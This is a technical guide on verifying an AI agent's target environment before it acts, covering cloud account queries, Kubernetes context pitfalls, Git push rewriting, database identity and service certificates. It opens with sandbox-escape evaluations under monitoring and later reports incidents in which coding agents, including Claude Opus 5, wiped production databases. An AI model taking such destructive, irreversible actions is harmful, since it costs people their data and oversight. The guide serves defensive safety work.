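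During the run, a monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and end the exercise if the model leaves the scope.

The requirements don't specify how to verify the configuration. An evaluator who read only the settings of the agent's own container would have missed the path through the target machines. Ding and colleagues test how the network behaves by running live probes against every release of their benchmark, but the network can change between runs of the same release. The incidents suggest a stricter approach of running live probes before every evaluation, from both the agent's runtime and each target machine.

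Having the model attempt an escape partly makes up for the limits of fixed probes, because a capable model will try routes the probes don't cover. If it fails, the evaluator learns that this model did not find a way out in the time allowed.

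## Confirming the cloud account and the cluster

When a cloud provider or cluster authenticates a request, it uses the attached credential to determine which account the agent has there. A successful connection alone doesn't show which account that is. For a preflight check, the agent's identity is therefore the one the remote system returns when queried. A profile name or user name in a local file doesn't confirm that identity, because anyone can change the name without changing the credential.

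`kubectl`, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes clusters, has a built-in command, `kubectl auth whoami`, that sends a request to the cluster and prints the user that the cluster recognised. The similarly named `kubectl whoami`, a small add-on that the Kubernetes documentation teaches readers to write, prints the user name stored in the local configuration file. If that file labels a production credential `staging-user`, the add-on prints `staging-user`. Upbound's *Verifying your identity*, part of the manual for a platform that uses Kubernetes tools, advises asking the server instead of inferring the user from the configuration.

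### The AWS call

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a request for exactly this purpose. According to AWS's *GetCallerIdentity*, the reply has three fields: the account that owns or contains the caller, the caller's full name (its ARN), and a unique identifier. For the shop's agent, the reply should look like this:

```
{
  "UserId": "AROAEXAMPLE01:job-2214",
  "Account": "111122223333",
  "Arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/restart-agent/job-2214"
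}
```

The harness compares `Account` with the account number in the record, and the part of `UserId` before the colon with the role ID. The part after the colon is a session name that whoever requests the credentials can usually choose, so it has no value as evidence. The ARN is easier to read, but apart from the account number it contains only names, which a later role could reuse.

The format of `UserId` depends on the type of caller. For an ordinary user, it is a single identifier with no session name. For a federated user, who received temporary credentials under a name that another program supplied, it contains only the account number and that name. A check that expects a role ID should report either format as a mismatch.

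The call needs no permissions and works even if an administrator has explicitly denied it, because AWS returns the same information when it refuses access. A missing permission therefore can't cause a failure. If the call fails, the credentials are absent, expired or invalid, or the request didn't get through, and in each case the result is unknown.

The shop's record lists four allowed outbound destinations, none of them AWS. The check can still work because AWS identifies the caller from the signature on the request. A program in the runtime signs the request with the credentials it finds there, and the harness sends it to AWS from its own machine. The harness must not sign the request itself, because AWS's reply would then identify the harness instead of the runtime.

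### Google Cloud and Azure

AWS credentials belong to one account, and most commands act on resources in that account. On Google Cloud and Azure, one credential often has access to several projects or subscriptions, so the agent needs one query to identify the caller and another to identify the project or subscription its commands will act on.

Google Cloud groups resources into projects. Each project has a display name that people can change, an ID that its creator chose, and a number that Google assigned. The ID and number are both permanent, but IDs such as `shop-staging` and `shop-staging-2` are easy to confuse, so the record should hold the number.

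To identify the caller, the harness can send the runtime's access token to Google's token-information service, which returns the numeric ID of a service account. The token is a working credential, so the harness should not send it anywhere else. The harness then reads which project each tool is set to use and runs `gcloud projects describe` to get each project's number from Google. This command requires permission to view the project, and the harness should treat a refusal as an unknown result.

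An Azure tenant is an organisation's directory of users and applications, and a subscription is a container for resources and their costs. One tenant can have many subscriptions, so staging and production may well share a tenant. Azure puts the tenant ID and the caller's object ID in the access token. Microsoft's *Credential chains in the Azure Identity library for Python* shows both in a sample log and warns that such detailed logs can contain sensitive information.

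The access token doesn't specify a subscription, and `az account show` only prints settings that an earlier login saved on the machine. The harness should take the subscription ID from those settings and request that subscription from Azure's management interface, which returns its details from the server.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the caller | Reply to `GetCallerIdentity` | Reply from the token-information service | Tenant ID and object ID in the access token |
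| Stable identifier of the principal | Role ID or user ID | Numeric ID of the service account | Object ID |
| Stable identifier of the place | Account number | Project number | Subscription ID |
| Second query for the place | Not needed for the account | Describe the project | Request the subscription |
| Permission needed | None | Read access to the project | Read access to the subscription |

### Where tools look for credentials

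When a command doesn't specify credentials, most cloud tools look for them in several places in a fixed order. The table gives the order for AWS's command-line tool, Google Cloud's libraries and the default setting of Microsoft's Python library.

| Position | AWS command-line tool | Google Cloud libraries | Azure library for Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command-line options | File named in `GOOGLE_APPLICATION_CREDENTIALS` | Environment variables |
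| 2 | Environment variables | File created by `gcloud auth application-default login` | Workload identity, from the platform |
| 3 | Assumed role | Service account attached to the machine or service | Managed identity, from the platform |
| 4 | Assumed role with web identity | | Visual Studio login (Windows only) |
| 5 | IAM Identity Center (single sign-on) | | Visual Studio Code login |
| 6 | Credentials file | | Azure command-line login |
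| 7 | Output of a custom program | | Azure PowerShell login |
| 8 | Configuration file | | Azure Developer CLI login |
| 9 | The container's role | | Browser login (off by default) |
| 10 | The virtual machine's role | | Operating-system login, with an extra package |

AWS tools search several places for credentials and, according to AWS, stop at the first valid ones they find. Operators of hosted agents usually attach a role to the container or virtual machine, and the tools check there last. A credentials file that an earlier job left in the home directory therefore overrides the intended role. Google Cloud recommends the attached service account for production, but its libraries also check that account last.

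Azure's order is safer in this respect because the library tries platform-assigned identities before any login a developer left behind. Environment variables still come first, and Microsoft warns that someone could change them for a whole machine and alter the behaviour of every application on it.

The Azure library also moves on to the next source whenever one fails to supply a token. Microsoft lists this resilience as a benefit, but in an agent's runtime, a brief fault in the managed identity service could switch the agent to an engineer's leftover login, perhaps after the preflight check has passed. Microsoft advises developers to use one specific credential type in deployed applications. They can choose it in code or, with recent versions of the library, by setting `AZURE_TOKEN_CREDENTIALS` to a value such as `ManagedIdentityCredential`.

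### Two tools acting as different principals

Because credential search orders vary, two tools in the same runtime can act as different principals. On Google Cloud, the `gcloud` command-line tool and the client libraries use separate credentials. Suppose a setup script logs `gcloud` in as the agent's service account, but an engineer has created a credentials file for the libraries with a personal login. The agent's `gcloud` commands would use the service account, but a Python program it writes with the libraries would act as the engineer, and a check made only with `gcloud` would not detect the difference.

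AWS's new Python library, still in developer preview, has a similar problem. According to AWS's *Credential providers*, the library can assume a role only if an extra package is installed, even when the configuration file specifies the role. Suppose a default profile contains an engineer's access keys and an instruction to use them to assume `restart-agent`. The command-line tool acts as `restart-agent`. Under the documented rules, the new library without the package would use the engineer's keys directly instead of assuming the role.

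According to Boto3's *Credentials* page, Boto3 reads the configuration file of its predecessor, Boto2, before it tries the container's role. AWS's list for the command-line tool doesn't include that file. An old `/etc/boto.cfg` in a container image could therefore give Boto3 a principal that the command-line tool would not report.

AWS's *Credentials providers* (2025) notes that version 1.4.0 of the Kotlin library changed the default order in which it looks for credentials, so a routine upgrade could change the agent's principal even if nobody touched the credentials.

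The harness should therefore repeat the caller query with every cloud tool and library in the runtime, using the same shell and environment variables that the agent will have. It can't do this for a library that the agent installs later. Removing all credentials except the intended ones is better protection, because every search for credentials then either finds those or fails.

### What a Kubernetes context is

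`kubectl` and similar tools read a configuration file called a kubeconfig. It lists clusters with their addresses, and users with their credentials. Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files* describes a context as one cluster, one user and one namespace (a named subdivision of a cluster) grouped under "a convenient name". If a command doesn't specify a context, `kubectl` uses the current one.

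The context name exists only in the kubeconfig file, and `kubectl` never sends it to the cluster. Someone can rename a context with one command, so a context called `staging` may point to any cluster.

A context can also be misleading even if nobody mislabelled it. The `KUBECONFIG` environment variable can list several files, which `kubectl` merges. When two files define an entry with the same name, `kubectl` keeps the whole entry from the first file and discards the other.

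Suppose the shop's runtime has two kubeconfig files: `release.yaml`, which an earlier release job left behind and which points to production, and `staging.yaml`, which the platform team supplied. Both files use the cluster name `shop` and the user name `restart-agent`, but only `staging.yaml` defines a context, named `staging`, and sets it as the current one. If `KUBECONFIG` lists `release.yaml` before `staging.yaml`, `kubectl` takes the context from the staging file but the cluster address and credential from the production file. The merged `staging` context then points to production, even though each file is correct by itself.

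### Checks on a cluster, in order

These commands collect the evidence for the shop's agent:

```
kubectl config view --minify
kubectl auth whoami -o json
kubectl get deployment checkout -o json
kubectl get namespace kube-system -o json
```

#### Server address and certificate authority

The harness reads the configuration first because this sends nothing to the cluster. If the address is wrong, the harness can stop before it sends a credential to the wrong server. Inspecting the file first also protects the runtime, since the Kubernetes documentation warns that a specially crafted kubeconfig can execute malicious code. For example, the file can name a program that `kubectl` runs to get the credential.

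The kubeconfig normally also contains the certificate of the authority that signed the server's certificate. Most clusters have their own authority, so the fingerprint of its certificate (a short value computed from the certificate) helps identify the cluster and is worth recording. The file alone doesn't prove that the server holds a certificate from that authority, but a successful `kubectl` connection does, unless the file or a command-line option has turned verification off.

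The agent needs to compare the full address, including any path after the host name, such as `/k8s/clusters/c-xxyyzz` in an example from the Kubernetes documentation. Some organisations put many clusters behind one gateway, so the clusters have the same host name and certificate and differ only in the path. A firewall rule that lists permitted hosts can't distinguish them.

#### The caller

Next, the harness runs `kubectl auth whoami` to check which user the cluster identifies it as. The command uses the SelfSubjectReview interface. The request has no parameters, and the server fills in the caller's name, UID, groups and any extra attributes after authentication. Kubernetes' design proposal *KEP-3325* (2022) explains that these attributes can be hard to predict from the configuration because Kubernetes has no stored object for a user and may derive them from a token, a certificate or an outside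 login service.

By default, every authenticated caller may use SelfSubjectReview, but an administrator can disable it. It became stable in Kubernetes 1.28, and some older clusters lack it. An error therefore leaves the result of the check unknown, and the team can add a query that the older cluster supports.

The harness should compare the service account's UID with the record, as well as its name.

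Impersonation can hide whose credential is in use. Kubernetes lets a sufficiently privileged user send requests as another user, and a kubeconfig can request this for every command. Red Hat's *SelfSubjectReview [authentication.k8s.io/v1]* explains that the reply then describes the impersonated user. The check could return `restart-agent` for an administrator's credential, and any tool that ignores the impersonation setting would act as the administrator. The harness should treat an impersonation setting in the kubeconfig as a mismatch unless the record allows it.

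#### The namespace

The tool on the agent's side sets the default namespace for each request, so the server can't report it. Outside a cluster, `kubectl` takes the default from the current context. In a container that uses its mounted service account, `kubectl` takes that account's namespace unless the `POD_NAMESPACE` environment variable overrides it. A `--namespace` option on the command overrides the default in either case.

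Other tools have their own rules for choosing a namespace. MLflow, a system for tracking machine-learning experiments, looks up the namespace and the token independently, so the two may come from different sources. The harness can check which namespace a given tool uses by requesting the target without specifying one, then comparing the namespace and UID in the reply with the record.

#### The cluster's identifier

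The last query returns the UID of the `kube-system` namespace, which the record uses to identify the cluster. OpenTelemetry recommends it because Kubernetes has no built-in cluster ID and this UID changes only if someone rebuilds the cluster.

The record has to name the namespace as well as the UID. *Kasten Cluster ID and Cluster UID Discrepancy*, by nullsumme, reports that the cluster ID shown by Kasten, a backup product, differed from the `kube-system` UID because Kasten was using the UID of the `default` namespace. A team that copied Kasten's value into its record and checked it against the `kube-system` UID would see a mismatch on every run.

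Kubernetes also has an optional interface called ClusterProperty, which an administrator has to install. A cluster can use it to store an identifier under the name `cluster.clusterset.k8s.io`. Kubernetes' *KEP-2149* (2020) requires this value to be unique and constant only while the cluster belongs to a ClusterSet, a group of clusters under one authority. Two clusters that are not in the same set may therefore share a value.

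KEP-2149 recommends the `kube-system` UID as the value but also permits a readable name such as `cluster-1`. A readable name is about as informative as a context name, but it comes from the server. For a preflight check, ClusterProperty is most useful where the platform team already assigns and protects the values.

#### Additions to the shop's record

These checks need two values missing from the shop's record, so the platform team adds the namespace `shop` and the fingerprint of the staging cluster's certificate authority.

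The agent's permissions also need a small change. The agent is only allowed to read and restart one deployment, so the cluster would refuse its request for the `kube-system` namespace, and the result would be unknown. The team proposes letting it read that namespace's description, which doesn't include the secrets or programs inside the namespace. The approver signs version 5 of the record with these changes.

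### When two clusters have the same identifier

A restore from backup can produce two clusters with the same `kube-system` UID. Kubernetes stores its objects in a database called etcd, and a snapshot of etcd includes their UIDs. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* has learners delete an object, restore etcd from a snapshot and confirm that the same object has returned. The exercise records the object's UID beforehand to distinguish the restored object from a new one with the same name. The `kube-system` namespace would keep its UID in the same way.

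Matching UIDs are what the team wants if the restored cluster replaces the original, but they cause trouble if both keep running. Oracle's *Learn About Kubernetes Clusters Restore Based on etcd Snapshots* describes creating a secondary cluster in another region, ready to take over after a disaster. The namespaces, service accounts and deployments in such a cluster would probably have the same UIDs as those in the primary, so every Kubernetes UID in the approved-context record would match on both clusters.

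The server address should still differ, and so should the cloud provider's own identifier for a managed cluster. The certificate authority may be the same, because some restore procedures copy it too. A ClusterProperty value doesn't help at first, because it is also stored in etcd and the restore copies it. But administrators can change that value, unlike a UID, so a team that uses ClusterProperty could set a new value as part of its restore procedure.

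A backup tool that saves object definitions and submits them to a new cluster does not have this effect, because the new cluster creates new objects with new UIDs.

The opposite problem occurs when a team replaces a cluster. The new cluster has the same role but a different `kube-system` UID. One reply in *ClusterID for ClusterSet identification*, a discussion among Kubernetes developers, gives this as a reason not to make the UID the standard cluster ID. A preflight check would report a mismatch after such a replacement, which is reasonable because someone should confirm that the approval also covers the new cluster before changing the record.

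The same reply mentions a concern about accidental duplicates. Kubernetes used to generate UIDs partly from network hardware addresses, which could repeat in virtual networks. It now uses random values, but nobody had audited them for use across clusters. For a team with a handful of clusters, duplicates are much more likely to come from a restored copy.

### A context named "staging" that points to production

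The shop's network rules block the production cluster, so requests from a misdirected context would normally time out. For this example, suppose those rules are missing. The runtime has the two kubeconfig files described earlier, and someone has copied the staging accounts, permissions and deployment names to production.

A harness would stop at the wrong address. The table includes the later queries to show which of them would have caught the error.

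| Query | Output | Record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | `staging` | None | Not compared |
| Server address | `https://k8s-prod.example.net` | `https://k8s-staging.example.net` | **Mismatch** |
| Certificate authority | `9d41c7...` | `2bf708...` | **Mismatch** |
| Caller's name | `system:serviceaccount:shop:restart-agent` | The same | Match |
| Caller's UID | `c90a41be` | `51ad09c3` | **Mismatch** |
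| Namespace | `shop` | `shop` | Match |
| UID of `checkout` | `f3375ac1` | `b2066f18` | **Mismatch** |
| UID of `kube-system` | `e94b7d30` | `7c1f0e52` | **Mismatch** |

The caller's name and the namespace match because both clusters use the same names. Someone who checked the context, the account name and the deployment name would have seen nothing wrong.

The `kube-system` UID is the most informative field because the record lists `e94b7d30` as the production cluster. The UID would reveal the error even if the address were a bare number or a neutral name such as `k8s.example.net`.

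The wrong address comes from the leftover `release.yaml`, so the platform team removes that file from the runtime's image instead of editing the context. The team also revokes the production credential in the file and restores the missing network rule. The harness then repeats every check in a new runtime.

### Right account, wrong namespace or region

Suppose the context now points to the staging cluster, but the runtime has inherited the default namespace `shop-demo`, where the sales team keeps a demonstration copy of the shop. The AWS account, the cluster and the caller are all correct. However, a request for `checkout` returns the demonstration copy, whose UID is `0d62be94`, while the UID in the record is `b2066f18`. If the agent didn't compare the UIDs and its permissions also covered `shop-demo`, it would restart the wrong deployment.

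AWS regions cause a similar error. An AWS account can have resources in many regions, and the reply to `GetCallerIdentity` doesn't specify the region that later commands will use. Boto3's *Configuration* explains that an environment variable can override a single value from the configuration file. The account can therefore come from the intended profile while the region comes from an environment variable.

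Suppose another of the shop's agents deletes expired database snapshots in Ireland (`eu-west-1`), but its runtime has inherited `AWS_DEFAULT_REGION=us-east-1` from a different job. The shop stores its disaster-recovery copies in that US region. The account number and role ID match the record, so a check of only those two values would let the agent start. If its permissions covered both regions, it could delete the recovery copies.

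If the agent is set to the wrong region and looks for a database that exists only in Ireland, AWS returns a harmless-looking empty list or "not found" error, and the agent may create the database again.

The record for this agent needs a region as well as an account. The harness can run a read-only query for a snapshot that should exist and read the region from its ARN, as in `arn:aws:rds:eu-west-1:111122223333:snapshot:orders-test`. Some services, including the storage service S3, omit the region from their ARNs, so the harness needs a separate query to find it. If the agent's commands will run without a region option, the harness should run the query without one too, because an explicit option would hide the inherited region. A later section covers how to fix the account, region and context for each command.

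## Confirming the repository, the database and the service

After confirming the account and the cluster, the harness must confirm each system the agent will change. The shop's agent pushes to a repository, while other agents restructure databases or call a company's internal services. People can copy, move or reuse the names of any of these systems.

### What decides where a push goes

A Git repository holds a project's files and their history. An agent works in a local copy and uses `git push` to send its changes to a copy on a server, which Git calls a remote. The result of a push depends on several separate things:

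- The working directory determines which local copy Git uses. If the agent moves into a subfolder that is itself a repository, such as a bundled library, its next commands apply to that one.
- The fetch address is where Git downloads changes from.
- The push address is where Git sends them. It is usually the same as the fetch address, but a remote can have a different one, or several, and a single push then goes to all of them.
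- Address-rewriting rules replace the beginning of one address with another. Companies use them to redirect downloads to an internal mirror, for example.
- The branch is a named line of changes. A local branch can update a branch with a different name on the server.
- The commit is a saved version of the files, with an identifier that Git computes from their content and history.

Suppose an old release job left a rewriting rule in the image of the shop's runtime. These commands show its effect:

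```
$ git config remote.origin.url
https://git.example.net/shop/checkout-config.git

$ git remote get-url --all origin
https://git.example.net/shop/checkout-config.git

$ git remote get-url --push --all origin
https://git.example.net/shop/checkout-config-prod.git
```

The first command prints the address in the repository's own configuration, and the second prints the fetch address after any rewriting. Both are correct. Only the third shows that a push would go to the production configuration. The rule that redirects the push is in `/etc/gitconfig`, which applies to the whole machine, so nobody would find it by reading the repository's files. `git config --show-origin --get-regexp '^url\.'` lists every such rule and the file it comes from.

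These commands don't always show where a push will go. A plain `git push` may use a remote other than `origin` if someone has configured one. A dry run with `git push --dry-run --no-verify --porcelain` contacts the server and prints the address and branches that a real push would update, but doesn't send the changes. The `--no-verify` option stops Git from running the repository's pre-push script, if there is one. If the address uses SSH, the runtime's SSH settings can also map the host name to a different server, which `ssh -G` followed by the host name will show.

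### Why a repository's name is weak evidence

When someone renames a GitHub repository or transfers it to a new owner, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one. An agent with the old address can therefore push to a repository that now has another name and perhaps another owner. If someone then creates a new repository under the old name, the redirect ends and the old address leads to a different project, even though nothing in the agent's runtime has changed.

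A repository keeps its first commit through every rename, but that commit doesn't uniquely identify it. A fork, a copy of a repository that someone develops separately, contains the original's full history and so has the same first commit. If the shop's platform team created `checkout-config-prod` by forking `checkout-config`, comparing first commits can't distinguish them. The comparison can also cause false alarms, because many automated jobs download only the most recent commits to save time, and Git then reports the oldest commit it has as the first.

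Checking the latest commit has a similar limit. If the identifier matches and there are no uncommitted changes, the agent has the version of the files that a reviewer approved, but a fork can hold the same version. Looking the commit up on GitHub doesn't help much either, because GitHub stores a repository and its forks together and displays a commit from a fork under the original repository's address.

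On GitHub and GitLab, a repository's stable identifier is a number that also survives a transfer to a new owner. The harness takes the push address after rewriting, queries the platform for the repository at that address, and compares the number in the reply with the record. In the example, the reply contains `48213102`, which the record lists as the forbidden production repository. The harness should send this query from the runtime, so that it goes to whatever server the runtime reaches at `git.example.net`.

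The repository's number is unique only within one platform, so the record needs the host as well. The number also stays the same when a repository changes owner or becomes public, and a team may not want its approval to cover either change. The platform's reply includes the owner and the visibility, so the harness can compare those too. GitHub returns "not found" both for a repository that doesn't exist and for a private one that the caller isn't allowed to see, so that reply counts as an unknown result.

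### Queries that identify a database

Now suppose that the shop has another agent, which tests changes to the structure of the staging database. The database runs on PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, and one query collects most of the evidence:

```
SELECT current_database(),
       inet_server_addr(), inet_server_port(),
       pg_is_in_recovery(),
       (SELECT system_identifier FROM pg_control_system());
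```

The first line returns the database's name, which is rarely informative because staging and production often use the same one.

The next two functions return the address and port on which the server accepted the connection. According to PostgreSQL's *System Information Functions and Operators*, they return nothing if the connection uses a Unix-domain socket, a channel between programs on one machine. This can happen even with a remote database, if a connection pooler (a program that shares a few connections among many clients) runs on the database's machine and connects to the database through such a socket. The harness should treat an empty address as an unknown result.

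`pg_is_in_recovery()` returns true on a replica, a server that continuously copies another server and accepts no direct changes. A read-only agent may be approved to use a production replica but not the main server, and the two can be hard to tell apart without this check.

The system identifier is a large number that PostgreSQL generates when someone first sets up the server's data. All databases on that server share it, so the harness also has to compare the database name.

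In MySQL, `SELECT DATABASE(), @@hostname, @@port, @@server_uuid` returns the current database, host name, port and server UUID, and `SHOW REPLICA STATUS` returns no rows on a server that isn't a replica.

### A production snapshot in staging

Many teams fill their staging database with a recent snapshot of production, because realistic data makes for better tests. This is the hardest case for an identity check because, according to Packt's *Locating the database's system identifier*, the identifier stays the same when someone backs up or clones the server. PostgreSQL depends on this, and its *Streaming Replication Protocol* describes using the identifier to confirm that a replica started from a backup of the right server.

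The table compares the shop's two databases on the morning after such a restore, with invented values.

| Evidence | Production | Staging, restored from production | Does it distinguish them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database name | `shop` | `shop` | No |
| System identifier | `7391044826150937211` | The same | No |
| Replica status | Not a replica | Not a replica | No |
| Login with the agent's password | Succeeds | Succeeds | No |
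| Number of customers | 48,210 | 48,197 | Barely |
| Timeline | 3 | 3 or 4 | Sometimes |
| Server address | `10.20.0.15` | `10.40.0.15` | Yes, if the two networks use different ranges |
| Cloud provider's instance ID | `db-PROD7Q` | `db-STAG2M` | Yes |

When staging is created from a snapshot of production, the same login works on both because the snapshot includes the accounts and their passwords. A "staging password" given to an agent may therefore also open production if the password existed when someone took the snapshot.

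The timeline is a number that PostgreSQL increases after some kinds of recovery. A restore that replays archived changes produces a new timeline, but starting a server from a plain copy of its disk doesn't. Production's number also increases when a replica takes over, so a restored copy's number can differ from production's and later match it again.

A system identifier is more useful for ruling out a database than for confirming it. An identifier that differs from the record means the agent has reached a server with a different origin, but a match could come from the recorded server or any physical copy of it. A mismatch can also be a false alarm, because a major upgrade usually moves the data into a newly created server with a new identifier.

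The cloud provider assigns the instance ID, and a restored instance gets a new one. No database query returns this ID, so the harness has to link it to the connection. It looks up the approved instance's current address through the provider, then compares that with the address in the agent's configuration and the one the server reports. It should repeat the lookup on every run, since a server's address can change when a replica takes over.

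Even if the check confirms that this is staging, the snapshot contains real customers' data. The approver may have assumed that staging holds only invented data, so it is worth recording what kind of data the agent may see.

### Environment markers

A team can also label the database itself with an environment marker, a value that someone adds to a system to identify its environment, such as a one-row table containing `staging`. The marker is easy to read and doesn't depend on the network, but the agent must not be able to edit it.

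A simple marker is unreliable because it is copied along with the database. After the restore, the shop's staging database contains a row that reads `production`, so the agent stops unnecessarily, which is annoying but harmless. A copy in the other direction is dangerous. If the shop sets up a production database in a new region from a tested staging copy, the live database's marker will read `staging`, and the agent will pass the check.

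Adding the provider's instance ID to the marker makes such a copy detectable. The staging row would read `staging, db-STAG2M`, and the harness would check that it has reached `db-STAG2M`. On the new production server, the ID would not match and the run would stop. The restore procedure should write a new marker last, after removing any customer data that staging should not hold, so that no agent can start on a half-prepared copy.

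A marker written at the start of each run gives stronger evidence. The harness writes a random value into the approved database over its own administrator connection, then reads it back through the runtime's connection. An older snapshot won't contain the new value, but a live replica can, which is another reason to check the replica status. The harness needs a powerful credential to do this, and the test is reliable only if the administrator connection points to the right database. If both connections point to production by mistake, the test will still pass.

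### The Prisma and Supabase incident

In July 2026 a developer reported on Reddit's r/Anthropic forum that Claude Opus 5 had erased a live database by treating it as disposable. The post, "and just like that Opus 5 ultracode wipes the entire database", is by the user Alone_Ad_3375. *Incident 1676* in the AI Incident Database identifies the post and dates the incident to 28 July. The evidence for what the agent did and wrote comes from the developer.

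The project used Prisma, a toolkit for working with databases from program code, and Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. Prisma stores each change to a database's structure as a file of commands called a migration. Versions before Prisma 8 run the migrations in a second, temporary database, called the shadow database, to work out what structure they produce. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that Prisma normally creates and deletes this database itself. Some cloud hosts don't allow that, so the developer has to create one and supply its address.

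In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) describes how the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database while reworking the site's comparison pages. The developer used Claude Code's Ultracode mode and let the model explore the repository, run commands and fix problems in the database's structure and content.

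The agent wrote temporary program files and ran several Prisma commands. It then ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure, and passed the live database's address as the `--shadow-database-url` option. Prisma cleared the database, as it does with any shadow database, and began to rebuild it from the project's migrations folder.

That folder was out of date. The reset affected all 22 tables, and the site lost almost 130 entries about tools, 21 comparison configurations, and its users, reviews and likes. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared altogether because the old migrations didn't include them. A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and assess possible damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The site was a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of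 the content from backups and other sources.

#### Which check would have caught it

A check of the database's identity before the first action would have passed, because the developer had deliberately given the agent access to production, and the name, address and system identifier would all have matched the approved ones. The harness would have refused to start if the record had allowed only a development database and listed production as forbidden, but this developer wanted the agent to work on live content.

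The missing fact was which database could serve as the shadow. The approval covered using the live database as the site's main database, but the command used it as a disposable one. A record for this agent would need a separate entry for the shadow database and a rule that it must not be the live database.

To enforce that rule, the harness should connect to both addresses, compare the system identifiers and database names, and block the command if both match. A legitimate shadow database on the same server would pass because its name is different. Comparing the addresses as text would not be enough. Prisma's documentation warns developers not to use "the exact same values" for both, but two different addresses can still lead to the same data. Supabase, for example, offers a direct address and a pooled one for the same database.

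A simpler test is to check the `users` table for rows. A disposable database has no customers, so finding any rows would have been reason enough to stop. A marker table that identifies the environment is less suitable here, because Prisma would erase it along with everything else on the first run. A comment attached to the database itself should survive, since the reset clears the contents but leaves the database in place.

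The agent composed the command during its session, so a check at the start could not have included the address it would use. The harness would have had to run the comparison when the agent requested the command.

#### Safeguards in the tool

Prisma already had a safeguard for agents, but it covered only certain commands. Prisma (2025) announced that version 6.15 detects several coding agents, including Claude Code, and asks for explicit confirmation if one runs `prisma migrate reset --force`. Eleven days before the incident, Prisma (2026) extended the safeguard to `prisma db push --accept-data-loss`. Neither announcement mentions `migrate diff`. Its name suggests that it only compares things, so a reviewer or a filter for dangerous commands could easily miss it.

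Two users of Railway, another hosting company, reported this mistake without mentioning an agent. On Railway's support forum, bushmasterhtps (2026) reported losing about nine months of records in May, in *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*. The command took the shadow database's address from a variable called `DATABASE_URL`, a name that doesn't show which environment it points to. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi described a business database with 66 applied migrations that had no tables left afterwards. Neither user had backups, and Railway could not restore the data.

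In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's own blog, Madden (2026) argues that such losses are failures of the tool more than of the agent. Madden confirms that Prisma wipes a shadow database on every run without asking. Prisma 8 has no shadow database and plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the database's structure offline. Removing the shadow database prevents this particular mistake and is a better remedy than another warning.

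Prisma 8 keeps a marker in each database that records the schema version, and a migration won't run if that version isn't the expected one. Madden lists a wrong connection string among the errors this stops, but it stops only some of them because the marker doesn't record the environment. If staging and production have the same version, as they normally would just after a release or a restore, the migration will run on either.

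An ordinary identity check would have been enough in other cases. Madden mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables when asked to change one field, because the project's `.env` settings file pointed to production. Fortune (2026) reports that engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a website's live database, network and services when a setup mistake on a new laptop led Claude Code to confuse the real system with duplicates. If those users had approved only a development database or the duplicates, the first check of the target would have shown a mismatch.

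### What a certificate proves about a service

An agent may also call services, such as an internal payments system, which usually identify themselves with a TLS certificate. A public certificate authority issues one after checking that the applicant controls the domain name. If the agent's software verifies the certificate for `payments.example.net`, it has confirmed that a trusted authority issued the certificate for that name and that the server holds the matching private key. That server may still be a company's own proxy.

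Client software has to verify the server's certificate, but database clients often don't. By default, PostgreSQL's standard client library encrypts the connection if the server supports it, but doesn't check whose certificate it receives. The `sslmode=verify-full` setting makes it check both the issuer and the host name.

An agent can't tell from a valid certificate which environment it has reached. A wildcard certificate for `*.example.net` covers both staging and production. Services or clusters can also share a gateway, so two requests to the same host may reach different environments. The service may also be misconfigured. A staging copy of the payments system that still has the production database address will charge real customers, even though its certificate is valid.

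Recording a certificate's fingerprint doesn't solve this, and it creates extra work. Public certificates now last at most 200 days, and each renewal changes the fingerprint.

#### Workload identities

Some organisations give each service an identity that doesn't depend on its host name. The main open standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address:

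```
spiffe://staging.example.net/shop/payments
```

The part after the two slashes, `staging.example.net`, is the trust domain, which is a group of services that rely on the same certificate authority. The path identifies one service in that group. The service proves its identity with a certificate that contains the full ID. In SPIRE, a widely used implementation, software on each machine examines a process that requests a certificate before providing one, for instance by checking which Kubernetes service account it runs under. The certificates last an hour by default, so a stolen one soon expires.

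A SPIFFE ID can be much better evidence than a host name, but only if the organisation gives staging and production separate trust domains, as SPIFFE's documentation advises. The standard lets whoever runs the trust domain decide what the path means. Istio, a popular networking layer for Kubernetes, uses the trust domain `cluster.local` by default, so the payments service could have the ID `spiffe://cluster.local/ns/shop/sa/payments` in both the staging and production clusters. The record should therefore include the fingerprint of the trust domain's root certificate, which will differ between the clusters unless they share a certificate authority.

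A workload identity names the program at the other end but doesn't show which database it uses, because that depends on the program's settings. Many services report their environment on a status page, but the value often comes from an environment variable that someone may have copied with the rest of the configuration. The harness can instead reuse the random value from the database check. It puts the value in a harmless test record in the approved staging database, then requests that record through the service from inside the runtime. If the service returns the record, it is reading from staging or a live copy of it. The harness should run this test on each service where a request to the wrong environment could do serious damage.

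### Evidence for each fact

| Fact | Probe | Strong evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a push goes | `git remote get-url --push --all` and a dry run | Push address after rewriting | Fetch address, or the address in the repository's configuration |
| Which repository is there | Query the hosting platform from the runtime | Platform's numeric ID, with the host | Repository name, first commit |
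| Which version of the files the agent has | `git rev-parse HEAD` and `git status` | Approved commit with no unsaved changes | Branch name |
| Which database server this is | Compare the connection with the provider's records | Instance ID, linked to the current address | Database name, successful login, matching system identifier |
| Whether a database is the original or a copy | Write a random value elsewhere and read it back | Fresh value, and not a replica | Familiar data, an old environment marker |
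| Whether a database is disposable | Connect to it and to the main database | Different identifier or name, and no real rows | Different addresses, a variable's name |
| Which service answers | Verify its certificate | SPIFFE ID and the root's fingerprint | Host name under a wildcard certificate |
| Which environment the service uses | Request a fresh test record | Record from the approved database | Status page that reports "staging" |

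## Finding out what the credentials allow

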